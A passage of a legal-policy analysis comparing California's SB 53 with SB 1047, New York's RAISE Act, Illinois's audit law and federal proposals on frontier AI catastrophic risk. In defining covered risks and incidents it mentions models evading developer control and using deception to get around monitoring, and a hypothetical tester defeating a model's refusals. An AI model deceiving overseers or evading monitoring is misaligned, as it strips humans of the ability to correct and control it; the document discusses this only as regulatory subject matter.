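While the group worked, Wiener had a much smaller bill before the Senate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, describes two measures carried over from SB 1047. One would create a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research, but only if the legislature funded it. The other would protect whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model.

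An employee could tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a "critical risk". The bill defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. It covered broadly the same causes as SB 1047 (weapons, cyberattacks and crimes committed by a model) and added a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

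The employee needed only reasonable cause to believe that the risk existed, or that the company had made false or misleading statements about how it managed such risks. If an employee showed that a protected report had contributed to their dismissal, the company had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Developers also had to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who used it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

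The bill filled the gap the group had identified by protecting employees who reported a danger even if the company had broken no law. But it did not require developers to publish a safety plan, test a model or take care over its release. If an employee warned the attorney general that a model was about to be released with dangerous flaws, the bill gave the attorney general no new power to stop the release. These limits may be why the bill met so little resistance. The Senate committee received no timely opposition, and the full Senate later passed the bill 37 to 0.

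In March, Wiener told CalMatters that his office was considering which of the group's recommendations to add to SB 53, and he invited others to join the discussion. This statement is the best evidence that he was waiting for the group. Waiting made political sense, because a broad bill that came before the report would have drawn the same objection as SB 1047, and Newsom would find it harder to reject a bill based on his own experts' advice. By July, the bill was intended to carry out the group's recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

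## July to September 2025: SB 53 requires disclosure in place of a duty of care

Three weeks after the governor's experts published their final report, Wiener turned SB 53 into a disclosure bill based on their recommendations. His amendments of 8 July required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster, both of which the Senate had already approved. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly amended the bill again on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The Assembly passed the final version on 12 September by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 8. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Senate's vote, gives the Assembly result as 45 to 7, perhaps from an early count. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly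 a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to tell the truth about it. It does not require developers to take reasonable care, and it does not ban the release of a dangerous model.

### Who and what the law covers

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer, so a company can cross the threshold in stages. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of its affiliates, so a small frontier developer owned by a large corporation can qualify.

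Most of the duties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. But the section on civil penalties names only large developers, so the attorney general cannot fine a smaller one under this law.

The law deals only with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

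- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This definition appears to exclude an attack on a power grid if criminals direct it themselves, however much a model helps them. SB 1047 had covered attacks on critical infrastructure without requiring that the model act unsupervised.

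The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, falls in share value, and information available in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The last exclusion probably does not apply to a new synthesis of scattered virology papers, and the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 would not have excluded one either.

### The frontier AI framework

A large developer's "frontier AI framework" must describe how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous abilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and its review of those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to serious incidents, and the risk that a model used in-house will evade oversight.

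The developer decides what to write under each heading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in September that the bill prescribed no particular standards and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could address the use of outside evaluators by stating that it uses none.

SB 53 probably sets some minimum for what a framework must contain, because it defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document with no safeguards would hardly fit that definition, and a developer can be liable for failing to publish "a compliant document". A court may therefore have to decide how little a framework can contain. That test is much easier to pass than SB 1047's, under which a court could have asked whether the protections in the plan were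 those of a careful company.

The law's strongest requirement is that developers must "comply with" their own frameworks. Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers define their own protocols, publish them, "and then they will have to follow them". A company that promises to test whether each new model can help with pathogens now breaks the law if it skips the tests, even if the model is harmless.

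This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a promise to "consider appropriate evaluations" is almost impossible to break, unlike a commitment to a particular test and passing score. SB 1047 dealt with this problem by requiring commitments specific enough for an outsider to check, but SB 53 has no such rule.

Developers can also change their frameworks, which they must review at least once a year. They must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but the law sets no standard for the justification. Read literally, this would let a company loosen a commitment, release a model under the looser version and publish the change up to 30 days after making it. If the company claimed in the meantime to be following its published framework, that could be a false statement.

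### Reports on models and incidents

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It can include this information in a system card, the document that many companies already publish with a new model.

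A company does not have to publish this report for a model used only in-house. A large developer must, however, send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which handles the state's disaster response. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets out in writing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

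Developers must also report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

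If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The deadline applies only to critical safety incidents. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, and the developer notices the same day. Nobody has been hurt, so the theft does not fit the first item on the list, and neither deadline applies. The developer may not have to report the theft until the thieves have used the model to hurt someone.

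Deception by a model is the only kind of incident on the list that gives the state a warning before anyone is harmed. This is hard to reconcile with the legislature's finding, in the law's opening section, that prompt reports are essential for informing the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks".

OES must review the incident reports that developers send, and it may review reports from the public. OES or the attorney general may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027, OES must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. If the federal government adopts an incident-reporting rule at least as strict as California's, OES may let developers comply with that rule instead.

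### False statements and penalties

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that "was reasonable under the circumstances".

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

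The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. The maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold, although a court might count several violations in a single release.

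These penalties are broader than those in SB 1047 in one respect, because a company can owe one for breaking a promise even if the breach caused no harm or imminent threat. But SB 53 does not provide for the court orders available under SB 1047, so a developer that openly breaks its framework could pay the fine and keep its model on the market.

### Whistleblowers

The law keeps the main whistleblower rules from the spring version, including the burden of proof in retaliation cases and the anonymous reporting channel that large developers must run. A protected report must concern a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Successful plaintiffs can recover attorney's fees, and employees can ask a court for a temporary order while their case continues. If a report made through the channel accuses a director, the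 company does not have to share it with that director.

SB 53's whistleblower section protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not protect an engineer who works on something else and learns of a danger, or an outside contractor hired to test a model. However, California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report violations of state law, and SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own safety framework. An engineer at such a company who reports that it skipped a promised test is therefore reporting a violation of state law. This partly closes the gap that the governor's experts had identified.

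### Where the language of care survives

SB 53 keeps several phrases from negligence law but uses them differently. Foreseeability in negligence law helps determine whether a defendant should have guarded against a harm, while the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" in SB 53 helps determine which risks a developer must describe and manage under its own framework. A developer would not break the law by omitting a danger that nobody could have foreseen.

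The exception for honest mistakes comes closer to a real duty of care, because it covers a false statement only if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose a company tests its model for a weekend and sincerely announces that the model cannot help anyone make a pathogen. If the claim is false, a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to make it on so little evidence, which is close to asking what a careful company would have checked first. The law therefore requires developers to take something like reasonable care over what they say about catastrophic risk. But the company could avoid making a false claim by saying that it does not know whether its model is dangerous, and still release it.

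The legislature also referred to due care in SB 53's last finding, which states that the law aims to create more transparency, but that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This resembles the rule in *Flowers* that the care required rises with the danger. Findings explain why a legislature passed a law and can help a court interpret it, but they impose no duties on developers, and SB 53 attaches no penalty to this one. Legislators evidently thought that disclosure would not be enough without care, but they required only disclosure.

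Under section 5(c), the duties in SB 53 are "cumulative" with any others and do not relieve anyone of an existing duty or limit existing rights or remedies. An injured person can therefore still sue a developer for negligence, and nothing in SB 53 makes compliance a defence. The clause preserves any duty of care a developer already owed but does not confirm that one existed. Another clause overrides rules that cities or counties adopted after the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it does not affect state negligence law.

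### What changed over the summer

The table shows the main changes to SB 53 across its two July 2025 versions and the enacted text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described both July versions in its analysis for a 16 July hearing.

| Provision | 8 July | 17 July | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
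| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | Not specified | $10 million, with lower tiers | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Always reportable | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Published | Published | Confidential summaries to OES |
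| Reasons for releasing a model | Published if the release would pose a catastrophic risk | Published for every release | Not required |

Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50, shown in the first row, made the law cover more risks, though it is sometimes mistaken for a concession to industry. Most of the other changes after 17 July weakened the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that they were meant to address the opposition's concerns. They were extensive enough that the bill had to return to the committee on 11 September, after amendments on the Assembly floor that Bauer-Kahan called substantial, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

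In July, the committee had argued strongly for audits. It compared developers who assess themselves to students who grade their own exams, and wrote that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification". Because few firms could do the work, it proposed delaying the audits until 2030. The auditors would have checked whether a developer was following its safety framework and whether the framework was clear enough to judge, but not whether it was good enough. Removing the audits therefore weakened the duty to follow the framework more than any other part of the law. The attorney general now has to learn that a developer has broken its framework from the company's own documents, an employee or an outside investigation.

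The July version also set penalties in tiers, based on the danger and on whether the company acted knowingly. For the least serious violations, companies had 30 days to correct the problem before any penalty applied. The enacted law replaced the tiers with a single maximum and dropped the grace period, so the change did not entirely favour developers.

In July, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) described a critical safety incident as something like the theft of sensitive technical details, an example that the change to incident reporting later removed. The 17 July version would also have required a developer to tell the state when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The enacted law does not require this, although the company's test results should appear in its transparency report if it releases the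 model.

The last row of the table may matter most to the question of care. The July versions would have required a developer to publish its reasons for a release and the limitations of the assessments behind it. At first this applied only if the release would pose a catastrophic risk, and then it applied to every release. A court in a later negligence case could have compared those reasons with a careful company's reasoning. The enacted law requires summaries of the tests and their results but doesn't require the company to publish its reasons.

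SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's rule that the attorney general could ask for an unredacted safety plan. The 8 July text already lacked this rule, so it was not one of the September cuts. Both that text and the enacted law require developers only to keep the redacted information for five years. The attorney general could probably obtain it through discovery in a lawsuit, but would need grounds to sue first.

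The July versions of the bill required developers to "write, implement, and" publish their plans, and the enacted law added "comply with". But the July versions also required the plan to describe the developer's practices "in specific detail", a phrase the enacted law dropped. The final text therefore makes the duty to follow the plan more explicit but allows the plan to be vaguer.

### Supporters and opponents

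KQED (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. In a letter to legislators, reprinted in the Assembly's floor analysis, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It said that it and its main competitors already published safety frameworks and system cards, but argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back on both. It preferred federal regulation but did not want to wait for Congress.

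Anthropic had reason to be pleased, because SB 53 closely resembles half of what it had proposed in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. SB 53 omits the other half, under which the quality of a company's plan would have counted in deciding its liability after a catastrophe. The law adds penalties for broken promises, but a company that makes weak promises and keeps them still faces only public disapproval, which Amodei had called a very soft incentive. Anthropic's letter did not raise the point again.

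OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, does not appear among the supporters or opponents in the committee's analysis of 11 September, and neither do Google and Meta. They may still have objected to SB 53, since companies often leave lobbying to their trade associations.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote jointly that they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it further. They thanked Wiener for the September changes but listed several remaining objections. Their best argument, which the governor's experts had also made, was that the revenue threshold would exempt small companies with dangerous models. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as having built an influential model with limited resources. The groups slightly overstated the exemption when they wrote that the bill applied only to developers with at least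 $500 million in revenue, because smaller frontier developers still have some duties. But the attorney general cannot fine those smaller developers under the law, so the difference may not matter much in practice.

Their complaint about penalties was weaker. They warned of a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error", but that is the maximum, and the amount must depend on the severity of the violation. They had better grounds for requesting time to correct mistakes, since the July version had allowed it for minor violations. They also wanted the bill to state that a developer was not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. The enacted law has no such provision, although most of its duties concern the developer's own conduct and models.

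The bill's sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. In July, Encode AI (2025) welcomed the expanded bill as a "trust-but-verify" approach, a phrase the governor's experts had used. In a letter reprinted by the California Senate Rules Committee, the sponsors said the bill carried out four of the experts' recommendations: published safety plans, published test results, incident reports and stronger whistleblower protections. They stressed that it would require little beyond what large companies were already doing voluntarily. That was a good argument for the bill, but it also means the law mainly stops companies from abandoning these practices or being dishonest about them.

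The letter appears to describe an earlier version of the bill, since it praised a provision that is not in the enacted law, based on the idea that developers should explain how they justify their safety decisions. The sponsors had asked for more verification than they received but still supported the bill after the cuts. Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

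### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

The table matches the main duties and powers in the enrolled version of SB 1047 with their counterparts in SB 53.

| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million | Covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue |
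| Safety and security protocol before training, with protections that would meet the duty of reasonable care | Frontier AI framework describing the developer's approach, with no standard for its quality |
| Duty to follow the protocol | Duty to follow the framework |
| Reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures, and safeguards before release | No counterpart, apart from the finding about "due care" |
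| Ban on using or releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No counterpart |
| Ability to shut a model down | No counterpart |
| Cybersecurity protections before training | Description of how the developer secures unreleased weights, and a duty to follow it |
| Record of tests and results detailed enough for outsiders to repeat | Published summaries of assessments and results |
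| Annual outside audit from 2026 | No counterpart, apart from a description of how the developer uses outside evaluators |
| Signed statement of compliance | No counterpart, but a ban on misleading statements about compliance |
| Unredacted protocol available to the attorney general on request | Duty to keep redacted information for five years |
| Incident reports to the attorney general within 72 hours | Incident reports to OES within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
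| Checks on customers by operators of large computing clusters | No counterpart |
| Contract terms that waive or shift liability are void | No counterpart |
| Penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent, if harm or an imminent threat results | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, whether or not harm results |
| Court orders and damages available to the attorney general | No counterpart |
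| Board of Frontier Models, and a state agency that could update the compute thresholds | Annual advice from the Department of Technology; only the legislature can change the definitions |

SB 53 also contains two duties that were not in the 2024 bill's list of safety requirements. Companies must report regularly to OES on the risks of internal use, and they must provide an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates. Both could alert people outside the development team to a problem early, but the reports depend on the company having assessed the risk, and the channel depends on an employee being willing to report it.

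The hypothetical developer from August 2024 could release its model under SB 53. Its study suggested that the model helped biology graduates with one more step in planning a pathogen, possibly two, and a tester had got past the model's refusals in two days. Suppose the company has more than $500 million in revenue, and its framework requires stronger safeguards only when the average gain is more than two steps. The company has followed its framework, so it can release the model with a truthful summary of its assessments. If those assessments included the attempt to get past the refusals, the company cannot present the refusals as reliable in the summary. The attorney general would have no case under SB 53, even with convincing evidence that a careful company would have waited. If the framework had instead barred the release of any model whose refusals a tester could defeat, the release would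 be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. SB 1047 could have allowed a $20 million penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 would still give the attorney general no power to take the model off the market.

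## June 2025 to late 2026: New York, Illinois and Washington face the same choice

In June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53, New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if legislators replaced most of its text with California's. Illinois then enacted a version of SB 53 with annual audits. Meanwhile, the Trump administration tried to discourage states from regulating AI, and members of Congress drafted federal disclosure rules much like SB 53's.

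### New York's ban on dangerous releases

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which passed both houses on 12 June 2025. The vote was 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate, based on the party totals in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, an online commentary on the bill.

As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. They could not deploy a model, even in-house, if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and they had to put "appropriate safeguards" against such a risk in place before deployment. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or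 by criminal conduct by a model without meaningful human involvement.

The bill never mentioned reasonable care or reasonable assurance, but it required the developer's safety plan to describe "reasonable protections and procedures" that would appropriately reduce the risk. A court could therefore have rejected a plan for being careless. In most other respects the bill was lighter than SB 1047. It imposed no safety duties before training and did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. The June text also lacked outside audits and whistleblower protections, which an early draft had included, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

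Gounardes compared the bill to rules on seat belts and airbags in a statement (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). *RTFB the RAISE Act* called it "centrally a transparency bill". This fairly described most of its provisions, but the bill went beyond transparency by letting the attorney general ask a court to stop a release.

The ban was probably weaker than it looked, because the bill limited when harm caused by other people counted. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the terrorist's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The word "probable" could have been a serious obstacle. A developer with 100 million users might foresee that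 one of them could attempt an attack, but it could argue that an attack was not the probable result of releasing its model. SB 1047 had no such condition and required only that the model had materially enabled the harm.

### Hochul's rewrite

New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, and *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes Hochul as using this practice actively. Her opening offer on RAISE copied SB 53 almost verbatim, according to *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (City & State New York, 2025). After a stalemate, the sponsors won some changes to her proposal, and she signed the original bill on 19 December 2025.

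Bores introduced the agreed replacement on 6 January (New York State Assembly, 2026). According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, the Senate passed its version by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January, the Assembly passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Provision | RAISE Act passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
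| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on training compute | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | "Reasonable protections" that would appropriately reduce the risk | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" ten subjects |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Records of tests | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries |
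| Unredacted safety plan | Available to the attorney general on request | Developer keeps redacted information for five years |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at imminent risk |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
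| Court orders | Available to the attorney general | No provision |

The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days. The 72 hours start once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But the sponsors accepted California's list of incidents, which leaves out a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

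They also won a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, paid for by the developers. The office can make rules, including rules that require developers to publish more information or send it their frameworks, which could restore some of the access that officials lost. California gave no agency similar powers. The sponsors' announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), presents the office and the stricter reporting rules as protections beyond California's. But New York's law has no counterpart to SB 53's whistleblower protections.

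The amended law still forbids some deployments, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of its owners and contacts. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The law therefore forbids a company from releasing even a harmless model without the statement, but allows one that files it, follows its own framework and reports honestly to release a dangerous model. The law mentions care only in its opening findings, which repeat California's sentence about developers "taking due care" and its concern about systems built without "careful diligence and reasonable precaution".

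### Why New York followed California

In her approval message, quoted by Berman and Oberfield, Hochul justified the rewrite by saying that the June bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her criticism was fair for "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards", which the bill did not define. But her replacement specifies only the subjects a developer must write about and lets the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards. It makes clearer what a company must publish, but not how safe a model has to be.

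Her other reason was consistency between states. She said the law would create "a unified benchmark" among leading technology states while the federal government failed to act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Technology lobbyists had made the same argument, and the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Uniform rules save companies money, but New York could have added a ban on dangerous releases without contradicting SB 53, because a developer could have obeyed both laws by following the stricter one.

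In City & State New York, Gounardes blamed pressure from an industry "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws". Bores was more optimistic and said the deal proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step".

*The new frontier*, published by the privacy association IAPP, calls New York's rapid alignment an example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other governments adopt California's rules. This makes New York a weaker test of whether California's result was specific to California, because when Hochul chose between requiring care and requiring disclosure, Newsom had already signed a disclosure law that she could copy and industry could accept. The legislatures' votes are more independent evidence. Both legislatures passed, by wide margins, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and both governors kept it from becoming law.

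### Illinois adds auditors

Illinois legislators never sent their governor such a ban. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, SB 315 had been dormant for a year when Senator Mary Edly-Allen began amending it in May 2026. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House by 110 to 0 six days later. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The Springfield Business Journal quoted him as saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling.

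The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, copies most of SB 53 almost word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the ten subjects a framework must cover, the rule against misleading statements and the anonymous reporting channel. It keeps California's looser requirement that a framework describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. It takes its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its penalties of $1 million and then $3 million from New York. The duty to publish and follow a framework begins in January 2028.

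The act contains no duty of care and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. It also has no findings, so it lacks even the sentence about due care.

Its main addition is an annual audit, also starting in 2028. A large developer must hire an outside firm with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to work on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

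The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. It compares Illinois's SB 315 to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. An Illinois auditor can confirm that a developer applied its threshold without judging whether the threshold was safe, just as an accountant can confirm that a company reported a loss correctly without judging whether its business plan was sensible.

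The hypothetical developer from the previous sections had a model that helped biology graduates with about one more step in planning a pathogen, and its framework required stronger safeguards only above two steps. The developer would pass the audit if it ran the promised study and reported it honestly. If its staff skipped the study or quietly changed the scoring, the auditor would have the records to discover it, while in California the attorney general might never find out.

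The auditor may sometimes come closer to judging care. The audit covers the act's whole section on frameworks and transparency, including the rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its exception for statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A thorough auditor would therefore have to consider whether the company had enough evidence for its claims.

The audits could also bring back reasonable assurance in practice. The act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", and reasonable assurance is the usual standard in financial audits. An Illinois auditor would probably seek reasonable assurance that the developer had kept its promises. In Wiener's mid-2024 drafts, the assurance concerned the safety of a model, which is much harder to establish. An audit that found serious violations would not stop a release, but it would give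 the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit.

Dunne (2026) wrote in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* in July that no other American jurisdiction required such audits. He said the California, New York and Illinois laws appeared to be "an intentionally coordinated set". The Republican representative Sarah Lightner also proposed audits in a Michigan bill, but CSIS reported that it was not close to passing. These bills suggest that legislators found it easier to strengthen the checks on a company's promises than to set a minimum for what it had to promise.

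### A proposal to exchange disclosure for immunity

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have weakened the duty of care that developers may already owe. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. A developer would not have been liable for critical harms from a frontier model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report.

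Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer that carelessly overlooked a danger would have been negligent but not reckless, so SB 3444 would have protected it from liability if it met the publication conditions. This protection would have gone well beyond the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, under which following industry custom helps a defendant but does not decide the case.

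The bill also offered other ways to comply, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. A developer with a broadly similar protocol could agree to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI or make a qualifying agreement with a federal agency.

Supporters of such a trade could argue that it gives every developer a strong reason to publish a plan, including those too small for the SB 53 duties, and that juries are poorly placed to judge a new technology after a disaster. But if a pathogen killed 200 people and a court found the developer's tests careless, the victims' families could recover nothing from the developer unless they also proved recklessness or intent. Weil and Arnold warned in 2025 that legislators might give companies this kind of immunity in return for documents.

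Three months later Cunningham became a sponsor of SB 315, which does the opposite and leaves existing duties and remedies in place, as do SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Neither SB 315 nor the RAISE Act gives victims a new right to sue or makes compliance a defence. New York's June bill already let developers argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, an argument defendants can usually make anyway, although Berman and Oberfield suggest that Hochul softened liability by allowing it.

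### Washington's attempt to stop the states

Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order's aim, as quoted in an article on Mondaq, was a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant" state ones. The order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and, according to CSIS, outlined possible restrictions on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

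A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depended on winning lawsuits and on the threat to withhold money. Berman and Oberfield called it an open question whether such suits would succeed. The order did not deter Hochul or Pritzker. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal law that would override "cumbersome" state rules, but only Congress could pass such a law.

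The administration then began to reconsider leaving developers alone. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the government was studying an order under which future models with major security implications would reach the public "after they've been proven safe". Critics had wrongly accused SB 1047 of demanding such proof. But the order Trump issued in June only set up a voluntary programme through which companies could give the government early access to their models.

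### Federal bills

Congress has considered a duty of care for a different problem. A comprehensive bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would impose this duty on chatbot developers, according to the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that opposes it. The group also objected that the bill would make AI developers liable for harms that existing law on unfair and deceptive practices does not cover.

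On catastrophic risk, the most developed proposal is the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says closely tracks the California, New York and Illinois laws. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, describes its main provisions on catastrophic risk:

- Section 102 would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, and make it a partial regulator.
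- Section 111 would require transparency and incident reports similar to those in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.
- Section 112 would have independent organisations audit developers under the centre's supervision.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override several recent state measures, including SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum, however, listed the sensitivity of federal pre-emption (the power of federal law to displace state law) among the reasons the draft might not advance in its current form.

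### Should SB 53 be the national standard?

Wiener said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, though it had been in force for only a month and he thought it was too soon to judge its effects. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) also reported that he predicted audits could return under California's next governor.

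CSIS makes a fuller case for building on the state laws. It argues that because three states had agreed on most of the details and large companies already did much of what the laws required, a federal version would cost those companies little and would end the differences between state rules. CSIS regards SB 1047 as the outlier. Experts told its researchers that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found that bill too burdensome at the time, and none of the later state bills it examined requires a shutdown capability. But widespread agreement shows mainly that companies and governors are willing to accept a rule. CSIS calls the measures with the broadest support a "minimum common denominator" and questions whether they are enough.

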